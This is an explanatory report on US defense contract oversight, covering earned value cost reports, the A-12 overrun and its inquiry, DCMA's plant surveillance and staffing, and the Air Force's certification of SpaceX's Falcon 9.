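On a large development contract, the main recurring deliverable is the monthly cost and schedule report. The contractor divides the job into work packages, sometimes more than 100,000 of them, and gives each a budget and a date. Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, explains how to read the result using three figures:

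- planned value, the budget for the work scheduled to be complete by now;
- earned value, the budget for the work that is actually complete;
- actual cost, what the completed work has cost.

Suppose the radar's development has a budget of $1,000 million. By now the company should have completed work budgeted at $400 million. It has completed work budgeted at $320 million and has spent $400 million. An official who compared only spending with the plan would see $400 million against $400 million and conclude that all was well. The indexes show otherwise:

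$$\text{cost index} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{actual cost}} = \frac{320}{400} = 0.80$$

$$\text{schedule index} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{planned value}} = \frac{320}{400} = 0.80$$

Each dollar spent has produced 80 cents' worth of planned work, and the company has done 80 percent of the work it should have done by now. If the remaining work goes as inefficiently as the work so far, the estimate at completion is:

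$$\text{actual cost} + \frac{\text{total budget} - \text{earned value}}{\text{cost index}} = 400 + \frac{1{,}000 - 320}{0.80} = 1{,}250$$

The radar is heading for an overrun of $250 million. A more pessimistic analyst, who expects the company to spend extra to catch up on the schedule, would divide the budget for the remaining work by the product of the two indexes, 0.64, and get a total cost of about $1,460 million. The company might claim it can finish for $1,080 million, but it would have to do all the remaining work exactly on budget after running 25 percent over so far.

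Christensen cites research on completed defense contracts which found that a contract's cumulative cost index usually worsens after the contract is 20 percent complete, but changes by no more than 10 percent. The radar is 32 percent complete, so by this rule its final cost would be between about $1,140 million and $1,390 million. The evidence comes mostly from older contracts. Christensen and Templin's *EAC Evaluation Methods* found that cost performance on contracts completed in the 1990s did not worsen significantly after the 20 percent point, so for more recent contracts the $1,250 million figure is probably a reasonable central estimate rather than a minimum.

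The report can miss problems. A contractor can earn full credit for finishing a part that is too heavy, and the credit for a half-finished part depends on someone's judgment of how much is complete. The schedule index moves back toward 1 as a late project finishes, because all the planned work eventually gets done. All three figures come from the contractor's own system, which government staff at the plant are supposed to check.

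### Warnings about the A-12

In the 1980s the Navy wanted a stealth attack aircraft to replace the aging A-6 on its carriers. In January 1988 it gave the development contract for the A-12 to a team of McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion, and the companies would bear any cost above the ceiling. The first flight was due in June 1990.

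The A-12 was a special access program, so officials needed specific clearance to see its papers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* reports that officials abandoned standard reporting procedures and passed information on verbally.

The monthly cost reports continued, however. *The A-12 Stealth Bomber* (2013), a teaching case from the management accountants' association IMA, describes how the Navy used them. Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's lead cost analyst on the program, studied the reports and briefed the program manager, Capt. Larry Elberfeld, who then wrote a quarterly summary for senior Pentagon officials.

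| Period | What D'Angelo told the program manager | Final cost in his quarterly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | $4.575 billion, or around $5 billion in the worst case | $4.12 billion (February) |
| Spring 1989 | $200 million above the ceiling | $4.415 billion (May) |
| Summer 1989 | More than $200 million above the ceiling; aircraft over 3,800 pounds too heavy | $4.415 billion again (August) |

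Her office's practice made the lower figures easier to use. Her written reports gave only the lowest estimate she could justify, which was based on the cumulative cost index. When a program is getting worse, good early months keep that index high, so recent months give a better forecast. Her supervisor told investigators that the practice gave the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program".

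The aircraft's CDR also identified significant technical difficulties in August 1989, and they remained unresolved when the review ended that December. The companies did not report how the difficulties affected cost and schedule. The Inspector General later considered the August session the logical time to start fixing the program.

That same month Tom Hafer, a budget analyst from the Pentagon comptroller's office, visited McDonnell Douglas and found that the company had not finished half the tooling it needed to start production. The program office let him read its answers to his questions only on the premises and without taking notes. D'Angelo had orders not to discuss the figures with him, but when he described what he thought they meant, she nodded slightly. His office drafted a budget decision that projected a one-year delay and a cost $500 million over the ceiling, but withdrew it after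 the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, objected.

### The billion-dollar estimate

In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. Betti's deputy wanted cost data for each, and on March 26, 1990 he obtained access to the A-12 reports for the Pentagon's cost analysts. Abba, who worked in their office, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that a colleague looked at the data the same day and called the contract a disaster. Gary Christle, the head of the office, compared the reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and within two days estimated that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

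Christensen later applied the standard formulas to the contract's figures for April 1990, in millions of dollars:

| Total budget | Planned value | Earned value | Actual cost | Companies' estimate at completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,046 | 2,080 | 1,491 | 1,950 | 4,400 |

The cost index was 0.76 and the schedule index 0.72. The companies had already overrun by $459 million but predicted a final overrun of only $354 million. To achieve that, they would have needed to do the rest of the work for slightly less than its budget. The formulas, which need only figures from the monthly report, gave final costs between $5.3 billion and $6.6 billion, and even the lowest was about $500 million above the ceiling.

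Christle briefed Betti on April 4, and an official from Betti's staff mentioned the estimate to Cheney the next day. Nobody presented it as urgent. Betti considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and Christle's figures didn't match those of the Navy and the companies. On April 13 Betti called the heads of both companies, who assured him that the contract was under control. He then passed their view to Cheney without mentioning that his own staff disagreed.

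On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program should go ahead with fewer aircraft. On May 10 Elberfeld told two of his superiors that the companies had admitted they were at or over the ceiling. The Navy nevertheless ordered six production aircraft for $1.198 billion on May 31. The next day the companies announced that the first flight would be late, that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications, and that they could not absorb the overrun.

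Betti's caution was partly reasonable. The estimate was days old, and even the Inspector General thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to reconcile it with the Navy's figures by April 5. But Cheney did not testify for another three weeks, and the comptroller's office had raised similar concerns six months earlier. Secrecy had also weakened Christle's position. He looked like a newcomer only because nobody had let him see the data for the contract's first two years.

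### The 1990 inquiry

Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ordered an inquiry in July 1990. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led a team that interviewed 60 people and collected about 9,000 documents. The team reported in November that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but people had not used them properly. It found Elberfeld's projections unreasonably optimistic and faulted two admirals above him, one for inadequate oversight and the other for failing to keep the Navy's acquisition chief fully informed. Abba writes that one admiral suppressed the bad figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next step.

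Christle, the analyst whose warning the report vindicated, was on the team and drafted the sections on cost analysis, so the report wasn't entirely independent of her. However, the Inspector General reviewed the Navy's account separately and considered it accurate.

The procurement system seems to share the blame, although Garrett blamed errors of judgment instead (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Errors of judgment explain why Elberfeld chose the low figure, but office practice put that figure in writing, and security rules kept skeptical analysts away. The payment rules may also have discouraged candor. The government paid the companies monthly as they incurred costs, and it had to reduce those payments once the estimate at completion passed the ceiling. Auditors found that McDonnell Douglas had left two higher estimates out of its payment requests, and that the team had received about $227 million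 too much, which the Navy said it later recovered. General Dynamics publicly reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 for the second quarter of 1990, while its partner McDonnell Douglas reported none, counting on cost cuts and on claims against the Navy that it had not yet filed.

Garrett forced one admiral to retire and reassigned other officers, including Elberfeld, who also lost a promotion to admiral. Betti resigned in December after the Inspector General criticized him for accepting general assurances. Abba, who worked for Christle and admired Betti, thought this was unfair because Betti had done more than any other official to make the Pentagon take cost data seriously. Christle received a medal, but D'Angelo and Hafer got lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators cited by IMA.

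### Cancellation and what changed afterward

The Navy terminated the contract for default on January 7, 1991. By then the companies estimated the development cost at $5.4 billion and the Navy at $7.5 billion. Pentagon cost analysts estimated about $10.6 billion, which also included the government's own costs. The Navy had paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, and GAO found that the government owned the data behind them. The Navy demanded the return of another $1.35 billion it had paid for work it had not accepted. The companies sued, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court before the parties settled in 2014. Abba testified for the government, using the cost reports to show that the companies had been failing to make progress.

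The inquiry recommended that program managers present realistic estimates with a best and a worst case, and that programs plan their cost oversight in detail before milestone approval. According to Christensen (2004), DoD also changed the contractor's monthly report to include high, low and most likely estimates of final cost. A range makes it harder to present the most optimistic estimate as the only one, although the contractor still chooses all three.

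Abba sees a real improvement after the A-12. By April 2000, the 115 largest defense contracts had a combined overrun of 5.5 percent. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because those contracts were on average only 60 percent complete and Abba had helped run the system he was judging. He also writes that by the time his own office discovered a problem, it was already too late, so he and Christle spent the 1990s helping program offices analyze the data themselves.

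## The Defense Contract Management Agency at the contractor's plant

The monthly cost report comes from the contractor's own accounting system, and much of the evidence at a design review comes from its test records. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) checks such records at the contractor's plant. DoD combined the contract administrators of the military services and its supply agency in 1990 and made the resulting organization an independent agency in 2000, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Management Agency* (2011).

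In March 2025 DCMA had nearly 10,000 civilian employees and slightly more than 500 military personnel, according to *Workforce Modeling at the Defense Contract Management Agency Provides Useful Estimates* (Gates, Bicksler and Wingfield, 2026), which summarizes a study by the research organization RAND. This workforce managed about 300,000 active contracts worth some $5.9 trillion, or roughly 29 contracts and $560 million per person.

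Those contracts cover about 17,750 contractor locations, so thousands of sites can't have a resident DCMA employee. The largest plants have their own offices. In 2010, 14 of DCMA's 40 primary offices in the United States were each inside a single plant, such as Lockheed Martin's in Fort Worth. Another 21 covered a region, and five specialized in one kind of work, such as aircraft engines.

### Who does what at the plant

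A procuring contracting officer awards the contract for the buying office, then decides which administrative functions to keep and which to delegate to DCMA. The federal procurement rules list 71 such functions. The Air Force, for example, might delegate nearly all of them on its surveillance radar but keep the job of negotiating major contract changes. For a major program, the program office and the local DCMA office also sign a memorandum of agreement.

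DAU's *General Guidelines for Documenting Surveillance* and GAO's 2011 report describe the main jobs on site.

| Staff | What they do |
|---|---|
| Administrative contracting officer | Decides whether the contractor's business systems are acceptable; can withhold payments |
| Engineers | Examine the contractor's systems engineering, its control of the design and its proposed changes |
| Quality specialists | Examine products and manufacturing processes, especially for parts critical to safety |
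| Industrial specialists | Judge whether the contractor has the people, machines, materials and methods to deliver on time |
| Government flight representatives | Approve the contractor's test flights, procedures and crews |

DCMA is partly separate from the program office. Its staff report through their own agency to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and Congress funds most of their work directly rather than through the program manager's budget. But the buying office chooses what to delegate to DCMA, and DCMA refers to program offices as its customers.

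### From a finding to a withheld payment

Suppose the radar has passed its CDR and the contractor is building prototypes with cooling plates bought from a subcontractor. The contract requires a pressure test on every plate, because a leak would shut the radar down.

DCMA's specialists first read the contract to identify its key requirements and decide which carry the most risk. They then write a surveillance plan, which sets out what they will check. *Surveillance Plan (SP)*, PDREP's guide to the database that holds these plans, describes a group from several specialties working on each one. The current rules, reissued in June 2025 (DCMA 2025), have separate volumes for quality, engineering and software. Under the plan for the cooling plates, a quality specialist compares the test records with the delivered plates every month.

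In October she finds no test record for 12 of 40 plates. The contractor has not met a contract requirement, so she can issue a corrective action request. DCMA (2013) defined the lower levels of these requests in slides for industry associations, and AcqNotes' *Production, Quality & Manufacturing*, a reference page on acquisition, describes the upper levels.

| Level | Who has to act | What can come with it |
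|---|---|---|
| I | Someone corrects the problem on the spot | No analysis of the root cause |
| II | The manager of the function concerned | A required response on the root cause |
| III | Senior leaders of the business segment | Reduced progress payments, disallowed costs or disapproval of a business system |
| IV | The company's top management | Suspended progress payments, or a halt to accepting products |

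A single misfiled record would be a Level I matter, but 12 missing records justify Level II. The contractor's quality manager investigates and reports that the purchase order to the subcontractor never mentioned the test. The contractor tests the 12 plates, finds that two leak, and rewrites the purchase order.

In January the specialist finds that orders for pumps and connectors also leave out required tests. The fault now appears to lie in how the company buys parts, so DCMA coordinates with the contracting officer and then sends a Level III request to the head of the radar division. DCMA doesn't have to go through the levels in order, so it could have sent a Level III request in October if the defect had been dangerous.

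Purchasing is one of six business systems that DoD's rules define, along with accounting, estimating, earned value management, materials and government property. If the administrative contracting officer finds a significant deficiency in the purchasing system, the officer can withhold part of the contractor's payments. For example, if the contractor bills $20 million a month, a 5 percent withholding would be $1 million. The officer might cut that to 2 percent, or $400,000, if the contractor submits an acceptable plan to correct the deficiency and the officer finds, after consulting an auditor, that the contractor is carrying it out effectively. A contractor without an approved purchasing system also needs the officer's consent before it places certain subcontracts.

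If the company still ignores the problem, DCMA can issue a Level IV request. Suspending progress payments would cost the company its whole $20 million a month, which would get top management's attention but could also stop work on a radar the Air Force needs.

A corrective action request must be based on a valid contract requirement. If every plate passes its pressure test but the plates are too small to cool the antenna, the specialist may have no breach to cite. She can still raise the risk in DCMA's monthly report.

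### The monthly program assessment report

*DCMA Program Support & Program Reporting* (Palmer 2020) describes the agency's program report as its main way of telling officials about risks to a program's cost and delivery dates. Palmer ran DCMA's division for major programs. As of January 2020, DCMA wrote reports on 163 programs, 134 of them major, and published them on the sixth business day of each month. It had redesigned the report in August 2019, partly because quarterly information was too infrequent for many readers.

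A team of specialists from the plant writes each report. It covers:

- the expected final cost of each contract and DCMA's own forecast of any overrun;
- the longest delay DCMA expects to a delivery or contractual event;
- the share of deliveries that arrived on time over the past 12 months;
- the number of open Level III and IV requests, and any disapproved business systems;
- the main risks, with the contractor's explanation and DCMA's view of that explanation.

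Every quarter the analysts build their own forecasts from the parts of the job, using earned value data and the problems that specialists have seen. For example, if a DCMA engineer thinks that retesting the radar's cooling plates will take five weeks, the analyst adds five weeks to that task in the schedule and runs a simulation. If the plates were already due to wait three weeks for the antenna, the radar will be only about two weeks late.

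Readers of DCMA's forecasts include the program office, the executives above it, the service's acquisition staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the DoD Inspector General, GAO and Congress. A program manager can dispute a forecast but can't keep it from the Pentagon. This could have helped on the A-12, where senior officials saw the program manager's figures instead of the higher estimates from the Navy's own analyst.

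The report may not lead to action, though. By 2020 DCMA was no longer active in the Pentagon review process for which it had designed the old version, and readers preferred dashboards to long text. Distribution is limited to government personnel, which excludes the support contractors who work for program offices, so outsiders can't easily check how often the report's forecasts are right.

### What residents see between reviews

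The radar passed its critical design review before anyone had made the cooling plates in quantity, so the reviewers could not have found the missing tests. Even a later review might have missed them, because the contractor knows the date months ahead and chooses most of the material. The DCMA specialist goes through routine records during normal operations.

Residents also see how the prime contractor manages its suppliers, which the program office has little direct view of. The prime is responsible for managing them, and DCMA assesses how well it does so by scoring 24 elements, from choosing suppliers to monitoring their performance. A low score leads to an entry on the program's list of risks and issues. For the radar, this assessment might have revealed the bad purchase orders before any plates arrived.

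DCMA also checks the monthly cost data. Palmer lists warning signs such as spending on a task that has no budget, or work reported as finished on a future date. DCMA can recommend that the program office reject the report, and it can issue a corrective action request if the contractor's data are late or wrong.

A design review is still the better place to ask whether the radar will work, because DCMA's staff mainly check whether the contractor is doing what the contract requires, and those requirements can be wrong.

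### The loss of staff and skills

Resident inspection requires enough people who know what to look for, and GAO documented in 2011 how DCMA came to have too few. The table gives GAO's figures for civilian staff and for inflation-adjusted unliquidated obligations, the money the government has committed to contracts but not yet paid.

| Fiscal year | Civilian staff | Unliquidated obligations | Obligations per employee |
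|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19,403 | $248 billion | $12.8 million |
| 2000 | 12,363 | $117 billion | $9.5 million |
| 2008 | 9,325 | $208 billion | $22.3 million |

The staff cuts of the 1990s were reasonable because the workload fell even faster. After 2000 the workload grew again while the agency kept shrinking, and by 2008 each employee was responsible for more than twice as much money as in 2000.

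By the late 1990s DCMA had also lost most of its cost and price analysts and was giving their work to contracting specialists. In one case, a contracting officer without an analyst's help wrongly blended a contractor's overhead rates into a single rate. The agency created a pricing center in 2009 and hired 279 analysts and cost monitors over about two years.

GAO found that industrial specialists at the offices it visited did not consistently go onto the shop floor. Several stayed at their desks, following production schedules on a computer or checking data entries, partly because the agency was short of clerical staff. They were judged mainly on how well they predicted delays, which they could do without leaving the office. A specialist who works this way learns little that a Pentagon analyst couldn't learn from the same data.

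The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew away more of DCMA's staff. Only about 2.5 percent of the workforce was deployed in July 2011, but deployments strained small offices. One had two of its ten quality staff overseas, and replacements had to drive more than 400 miles. Inspectors there did only the minimum required inspections. DCMA also reported a rise in customer complaints about defective products in this period. Reduced inspection is a likely cause, although contractors may also have been making more mistakes.

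GAO's most detailed example of a failed check concerns contractors' business systems. DCMA relied on the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which was also short of staff, to audit accounting, estimating and materials systems. Of 17 contractors GAO examined, 12 had at least one system without a timely audit, yet DCMA's contracting officers had kept many of these systems listed as adequate. One contractor's government business had grown more than sevenfold since 2000, but nobody had audited its whole accounting system since 1998.

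DCMA later began recording the date of each system's last review, so buyers can see when an approval is out of date. The shortage of audits remained, and GAO closed its recommendation on it as not implemented, noting that auditors needed to do 675 business system audits a year to reach their goal but had averaged fewer than 30.

Later reviews found similar weaknesses. *Pentagon's Contract Managers Have Room for Improvement*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counted 17 recommendations on better training for contracting officers and nine on stronger supervision that DCMA had not yet carried out in 2018. Open recommendations are a crude measure, because agencies can be slow to close the paperwork. But according to *Former Central Region commander reflects on his agency tenure* (Johnson, 2026), DCMA's own working group on product acceptance and payment still found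 gaps in the agency's policies in September 2025 and gave priority to new guidance, including a manual on acceptance.

### Cuts and reorganization in 2025 and 2026

DCMA planned in 2011 to grow to about 13,400 civilians by 2015. In September 2025 it had 9,471, close to its 2008 low, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). According to *Critical homework will help DCMA find balance*, a DCMA release on EIN Presswire about the start of the RAND study, the agency's budget had shrunk by $309 million, or 23 percent, over eight years. Labor accounts for about 86 percent of its resources, so it can't absorb a cut that large without losing people.

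DCMA's staffing model estimated that the agency needed about 12,795 people for fiscal year 2024, some 2,300 more than it had in March 2025, a shortfall of about 18 percent. DCMA has an interest in showing that it needs more staff, but RAND examined the model independently and judged its estimates solid for planning. The full study, *The Defense Contract Management Agency's Resource Workload Model Ecosystem* (Gates, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026), also reports complaints from staff that the estimates don't match actual conditions. The estimates assume current ways of working, so better software could reduce the number of people needed.

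In 2025 DoD froze most civilian hiring and offered staff paid leave if they agreed to resign, and its civilian workforce fell by about 10 percent. DCMA appears to have lost a smaller share, perhaps 5 percent between March and September. When GAO asked for evidence that DCMA had analyzed the effects of earlier cuts on the seven subjects the law requires, such as workload and readiness, the agency couldn't provide documents for four of them. More cuts may follow, since DoD's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included about 48,400 fewer civilian positions across the department, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026).

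DCMA has also reorganized, and now has a Systems Command and a Geographic and Systems Support Command. Vice Adm. Stephen Tedford, who became director in December 2025, told staff in March that the changes would help the agency keep pace with the move to portfolio acquisition executives, as DVIDS's *Director highlights DCMA strengths, acquisition transition in first SoCal visit* reports. He described DCMA as a "sensor" that supplies senior officials with data on the defense industry. That role still requires people on the shop floor, because the most useful data are those the contractor hasn't already reported.

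### Sharing the contractor's outlook

The radar's quality specialist may work in the contractor's plant for years. She depends on the contractor's quality manager to tell her about problems before they show up in the records, and a Level III request could end that cooperation. She also wants the radar to succeed. Over time she may see missing test records as the company does, as paperwork to finish later. Economists call this capture when it happens to a regulator, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith.

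The evidence that this happens at DCMA is indirect. The closest example is from the mid-2000s, when the agency was short of staff and decided to concentrate on what its customers, the program offices, cared about most. It organized its offices by product and withdrew most of its mandatory procedures. Its agreements with program offices made local DCMA offices accountable for results such as on-time delivery. One office promised an Air Force drone buyer zero-defect products and timely shipment.

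Those two promises conflict when an inspector finds a defect the day before a shipment. An office that has to answer for late deliveries has a reason to let the drone ship, which is also what the contractor wants. DCMA came to worry that it had shifted too far toward the customer, and in 2009 it began to restore central rules and regional commands. GAO found confusion, inconsistent surveillance and wasted effort in this period, but its findings don't show that inspectors ignored defects to please anyone.

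The outdated approvals of business systems are ambiguous in the same way. Officers may have left a contractor's accounting system marked adequate because they had grown comfortable with the contractor or because they couldn't get an audit. The DCMA officer for the contractor last audited in 1998 had asked for an audit. Lack of staff therefore explains more of DCMA's documented record than capture does. However, capture is harder to document, because a defect that a friendly inspector overlooks leads to no corrective action request.

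Senior leaders may be closer to program offices than to contractors. Tedford previously ran a Navy portfolio of drones and strike weapons, and the White House nominated his predecessor to lead the F-35 program office, according to DVIDS's *DCMA hails Vice Adm. Tedford as 10th director*. Such careers help DCMA's leaders understand what a program needs, but also make it awkward for them to criticize an office they have run or may run next. In March Tedford warned his staff that it was easy to become "compliance oriented" and said they also needed to be problem solvers. An inspector who only works through a checklist may miss what matters, but one who helps design the fix for a leaking cooling plate will find it harder to reject that fix later.

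DCMA has several safeguards against its staff getting too close to a contractor. One is that military commanders serve tours of about three years. But turnover can be disruptive. After one commander deployed in 2010, the position changed hands five times in 16 months, and officials said the instability contributed to poor morale and performance at a site where the contractor already had serious quality problems. The tours also do not apply to civilians, who make up about 95 percent of the agency.

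Supervision by specialty probably helps more with them. By 2011 quality staff reported to a quality lead and then to the office's quality director, instead of belonging to a mixed team assigned to particular contracts. DCMA made the change mainly to train new employees, but it also lets someone with the same expertise and less attachment to the contractor question a lenient finding.

DCMA's inspector general inspects the agency's offices. DCMA (2023) requires the offices to analyze the root causes of any failings found and complete corrective action plans, much as contractors must. The inspector general can examine the records of an office that has issued no Level II request in two years and ask why. Reinspecting a sample of the parts the office accepted would be a more direct test but would take quality specialists away from other plants.

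## Government insight into a rocket the company developed itself

DCMA's inspectors can enforce only what a contract requires, and design reviews and data deliverables also depend on a development contract. The Air Force had no such contract for Falcon 9, a commercial rocket that SpaceX had designed and was already flying. But the Air Force wanted to know whether Falcon 9 could safely carry military satellites, and SpaceX wanted to launch them. So the company let the Air Force examine its design, manufacturing and flight data for about two years, until the Air Force certified the rocket in May 2015.

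### What SpaceX stood to gain

From 2006 the Air Force bought its larger launches only from United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Prices rose, and by 2013 DoD expected the launch program to cost close to $70 billion through 2030, according to GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013). Members of Congress were also increasingly worried about the Russian engine in ULA's Atlas 5 rocket, as Shalal (2015) reported in *U.S. Air Force overstepped bounds in SpaceX certification*.

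In November 2012 the Pentagon told the Air Force to open up to 14 launches to competition. A company could bid while the Air Force was still certifying its rocket, but it could not receive a contract until certification was complete, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2015). In the first competition, only SpaceX was close enough to certification to challenge ULA. The Air Force had not finished certifying SpaceX's Falcon 9 by January 2015, when it planned to award the contract, so it canceled the competition and gave the launch to ULA. Even with certification, SpaceX was not guaranteed any work, and Falcon 9 was too small for the heaviest satellites.

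### The agreement and the review

SpaceX started the process in February 2012 with a statement of intent, which describes what a rocket can lift and how the company proposes to qualify it. The two sides then negotiated a certification plan. In June 2013 they signed a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company share technical information while protecting their intellectual property. By law, the government can contribute staff and facilities under such an agreement but cannot pay the company.

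Garges writes in *SMC Enters into Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with SpaceX* that the agreement covered data exchanges and protected SpaceX's proprietary information. The Air Force would not release the agreement in any form, according to *SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Certified for Military Launches* on Space.com, so outsiders can't check exactly what SpaceX had promised to show.

The Air Force's certification guide let a company make fewer flights before certification if it gave the government more data. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020), the options ranged from relying mainly on 14 successful flights in a row to flying as few as two times and opening the company's processes, designs and test data to extensive review. Either way, the Air Force wanted a design reliability of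 98 percent for its most valuable satellites.

A few successful flights are weak evidence of 98 percent reliability. A rocket that fails one launch in ten has an 81 percent chance of completing two flights without a failure, and a 23 percent chance of completing 14. A rocket that is 98 percent reliable would fail at least once in 14 flights about a quarter of the time. Long flight records are better evidence but take years to build up, so a new company that wants to compete soon has to show its engineering.

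SpaceX's plan required three successful flights, two of them consecutive. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the Senate that the company had completed all three within five months and hoped to compete for launches in 2014. The Air Force was still reviewing data from two of the flights at the time, and the engineering review caused most of the delay.

The Air Force examined the rocket's design and reliability, its safety systems, the company's manufacturing and systems engineering, how it managed risk, and its launch sites. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center Certifies SpaceX*, lists the work:

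- 125 certification criteria, which the Air Force divided into more than 2,800 tasks;
- three certification flights;
- checks on 160 requirements for connecting a satellite to the rocket;
- 21 major subsystem reviews;
- 700 audits.

The Air Force used 150 people and spent more than $60 million on the review, a modest sum compared with the satellites, which can cost $1 billion or more each. If SpaceX went on to launch 14 satellites at $1 billion each, the review would pay for itself by lowering the chance of losing each one by about 0.4 percentage points. This leaves out what the review cost SpaceX and the cost of a year without a competitor to ULA, which could easily be larger.

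### How far should a buyer review a commercial design?

SpaceX had expected certification by late 2013. After the Air Force missed a December 2014 deadline, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James ordered an independent review of the process. Larry Welch, a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff, led the panel, which talked to staff at the Air Force and SpaceX and examined the certification documents.

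Welch found a "stark disconnect" between the Air Force and SpaceX over the purpose of certification. The Air Force had treated it as a detailed design review and had dictated changes to the rocket and the company's organization. This produced more than 400 issues to resolve. Welch thought certification should only establish that SpaceX met the overall requirements, because the Air Force would later review each launch in detail. He also faulted SpaceX for assuming that its experience with earlier Falcon 9 flights would be enough and for not expecting to resolve any issues.

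Reviewing a design gives the government insight, but dictating changes to it is oversight, which the Air Force had not bought. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because if a reviewer says the Air Force can't certify the rocket with its current engine part, the company will probably change the part even if no one orders it to. SpaceX's expectations were also unrealistic, since asking to qualify with three flights instead of 14 meant asking for a close review of its data.

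Industry sources told Space.com that the delay was partly due to SpaceX's habit of adjusting its rocket between launches. Under the Air Force's guide, a change that substantially affected the rocket, such as a change in engine thrust, sent it back to the start of the process. That rule keeps the flight record relevant, because three flights of one version are weaker evidence about the next. But it also discourages a company from fixing or improving a rocket that it flies often.

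The Air Force's own practices were another obstacle. GAO reported that new companies would have to attach satellites with the rocket upright, even if they had designed it to be loaded on its side. Officials said they would keep the requirement even if changing it would save a lot of money, because the satellites were designed for upright loading.

### What the independent review changed

The panel reported in two phases. After the first, in March 2015, the Air Force and SpaceX agreed to revise their cooperative agreement. Under the revised agreement, described in the Space and Missile Systems Center's *SMC and SpaceX Formally Amend CRADA* (2015), the center's commander could certify a company that had demonstrated its ability to design, produce, qualify and deliver its rocket, even with some work unfinished, as long as both sides had approved a plan for finishing it. In March the unfinished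 work mainly concerned the second-stage engine, contamination control, and the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during launch. The Air Force certified the rocket two months later.

The second phase looked at the process for all companies. The panel recommended four stages, each with suitable requirements: eligibility of the company, qualification of the rocket, certification, and readiness for a particular flight. It thought that requiring full certification before a company could compete was unnecessarily restrictive, according to Via Satellite's *IDA Finishes Review of Air Force's Launch Vehicle Certification Procedure* (2015). The panel also thought the Air Force's standards had become too strict. Nobody had originally expected every launch to succeed, but a decade of successes had made that the standard. SpaceNews reported that the panel suggested a certification standard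 closer to NASA's, with less independent testing and more reliance on the company's own engineering.

NASA's inspector general reviewed the agency's response to the loss of a Falcon 9 in June 2015, a month after the Air Force certified the rocket. The auditors found that NASA had put every commercial cargo flight to the space station in its lowest risk class, whatever the cargo was worth, and had relied on the companies to evaluate launch risks. The loss shows that the 2,800 tasks and 700 audits behind the certification did not guarantee a successful launch. It doesn't show that the Air Force was wrong to certify the rocket, because even a 98 percent reliable rocket sometimes fails.

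The Air Force kept its access to SpaceX's information after the accident. "From 10 minutes after the incident until today, we've had full access," the center's commander, Lt. Gen. Samuel Greaves, said, according to *Greaves No Plans to Decertify SpaceX* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. His independent assessment was still under way and could in principle have ended the company's certification, but he said he had no intention of withdrawing it.

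In January 2016 the Air Force updated the certification to cover a newer version of the rocket, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Upgrade certified for National Security Space launches*. Some of the work to prepare that version for military missions was unfinished. Allowing work to continue after certification suits a product that keeps changing, but it depends on the company delivering the remaining data on time. The Inspector General raised this concern about a GPS satellite that SpaceX launched in December 2018. The Air Force replied that it had delayed the launch from May partly to finish the technical work, and that its commander could always withhold approval for a flight. After seeing more documents, the Inspector General dropped the recommendation.

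### Commercial purchases and other transactions

Certification gave the Air Force a close look at SpaceX's engineering, but the launch contracts that followed gave it much less information than it got from ULA. The Air Force bought these competitive launches as commercial items, which are broadly the kinds of products or services that private customers also buy. Under federal rules, agencies are supposed to buy commercial items where they meet the need, usually at a fixed price. In theory, competition keeps the price fair, so the government doesn't need to see the company's costs.

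GAO compared the two arrangements in 2015.

| Subject | ULA's non-commercial contract | Competitive commercial contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Price before award | Certified cost data from the company | No certified cost data |
| Progress of the work | Continuous access to technical, cost and schedule data | Evidence when the company reaches agreed milestones |
| Costs during the work | Monthly data, including subcontractors' costs | None until a summary report at the end |
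| Business systems | Six systems that DoD approves and can use | The company's own systems, without government access |
| Checks before launch | Large role for the Air Force and its support contractors | Mainly the company's own quality assurance |

Under a commercial contract, there would be no earned value reports like those that exposed the A-12's overrun. This made some Pentagon officials uneasy. The Air Force accepted it because it wanted competition and had already had a chance to examine the company's quality controls during certification.

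A fixed price protects the government from cost overruns, but it protects the satellite less well. If its rocket failed, the company would lose its final payment, which is 20 percent of the price. On an $80 million launch, the company would lose $16 million, while the government might lose a $1 billion satellite.

Other transaction agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement regulations, further reduce the government's default rights. The government has to negotiate any right to design data, test results or factory visits instead of relying on standard clauses. The Air Force has used these agreements to support its checks on new rockets, so they can include extensive review if the government has enough bargaining power.

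The Air Force had already learned how hard it is to recover rights it has given up. In the late 1990s it gave McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed Martin $500 million each under other transaction agreements to develop new rockets, and it bought 28 launches as commercial items. It expected private customers to keep prices down, but too few came. In 2003 DoD's estimate of the program's cost rose 77 percent. In 2005 the Air Force moved to contracts that gave it cost data, but ULA took until July 2014 to get the last of its six business systems approved. The Air Force never got the data for some hardware that Boeing had bought under the earlier commercial terms.

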